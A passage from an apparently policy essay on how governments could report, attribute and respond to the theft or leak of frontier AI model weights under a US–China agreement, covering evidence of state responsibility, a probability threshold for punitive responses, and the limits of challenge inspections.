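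Reporting a theft also carries a risk specific to AI. If Washington told Beijing that criminals had stolen an American model, Chinese intelligence could try to obtain the copy. The United States might still report the theft if it needed Chinese cloud companies to shut down servers running the model. A state that had deliberately given a model away would have no such reason to report it. The channel could therefore help with some thefts, but each state would have to trust the other to report its own leaks.

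### Deciding what the state did

After an alarm, investigators would need to find out whether the model is above the threshold and where it came from. If they have the weights, they can test its capabilities and provenance. If they have only traces of an attack, they may not be able to determine either, because an attack that a weak model could have carried out doesn't show that a frontier model has leaked.

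Investigators would then have to work out the state's part in the leak. Intent is hard to prove, but they can look at the precautions the state took beforehand and how it behaved afterwards.

| What the state did | Evidence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted the leak | Orders, payments or later protection of the recipient | Sanctions or withdrawal from the agreement |
| Neglected its duty | Missing controls, ignored alarms or a late report | A deadline for repairs and more inspections |
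| Failed despite reasonable care | Working controls, a prompt report and help with the investigation | A joint search for copies |

International law makes similar distinctions. In 1980 the International Court of Justice found that the militants' initial attack on the American embassy in Tehran was not itself an act of the Iranian state, but that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it. A government that discovered a stolen model and let a favoured company keep it could become responsible in much the same way.

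If a state is careful but its model is stolen anyway, it has broken its promise only if the protocol imposes a duty of result, as Bessent's "make sure" does. Even then, the other side might choose not to punish that state.

Governments could get known copies of a stolen model deleted, arrest the thieves and close cloud accounts that run the model, although none of these responses would recover every copy. They could also give defenders access to the same model to find and repair software flaws before the thieves exploit them. If the model helps people make biological weapons, companies that synthesise DNA could screen orders more strictly.

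### A false accusation or a missed breach

Suppose a response does harm *F* if the accused state is innocent and prevents harm *H* if it is guilty. The response is worthwhile if the probability of guilt is above

*F* / (*F* + *H*)

For example, a private question that causes 1 unit of harm and might prevent 20 is worthwhile at a probability of about 5%. Sanctions that cause 100 units of harm and prevent 60 need a probability of about 63%. *H* includes only harm that the response can still prevent. If thousands of people already have the model, punishing the state protects nobody from those copies, though it may deter the next leak.

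Missing a leak or making a false accusation could do great harm. Missing the leak of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon might lead to many deaths. A false accusation might end the agreement and its inspections, leaving both countries less able to detect the next leak. A government that accuses others on weak evidence also makes its later accusations less credible.

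It therefore makes sense to start with small steps. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first, and point to the standing commissions of experts that have handled ambiguous findings in arms control. If the answers are unsatisfactory, inspectors could check the suspicious site or company more intensively than would be practical for everyone, for example by interviewing more of its staff or sampling more of its chips and computing work. The prospect of extra checks would also give companies a reason to keep their records in order.

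### What an inspection on suspicion could still find

A challenge inspection like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be the strongest way to follow up a suspicion, but a model is easier to remove than a weapons plant. Overwriting a one-terabyte file at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes. If the drive is encrypted, destroying the key makes the file unreadable in seconds. A properly erased model also leaves no residue for inspectors to swab, unlike uranium, whose particles can remain on a wall for years.

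Inspectors might still find servers that nobody can explain, invoices for chips and electricity, or a network company's record of a very large transfer. They could also interview staff. This evidence could show that a group had the means to run a frontier model, but would rarely identify the model. Logs from declared sites would be more useful if the owner had committed to their contents before anyone suspected a breach.

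The best evidence would be the model itself, loaded in a server's memory. To find it, inspectors would need to know which building to enter, and to get there before anyone switched the server off. Even the two hours' notice that the IAEA gives for some buildings would be far too long.
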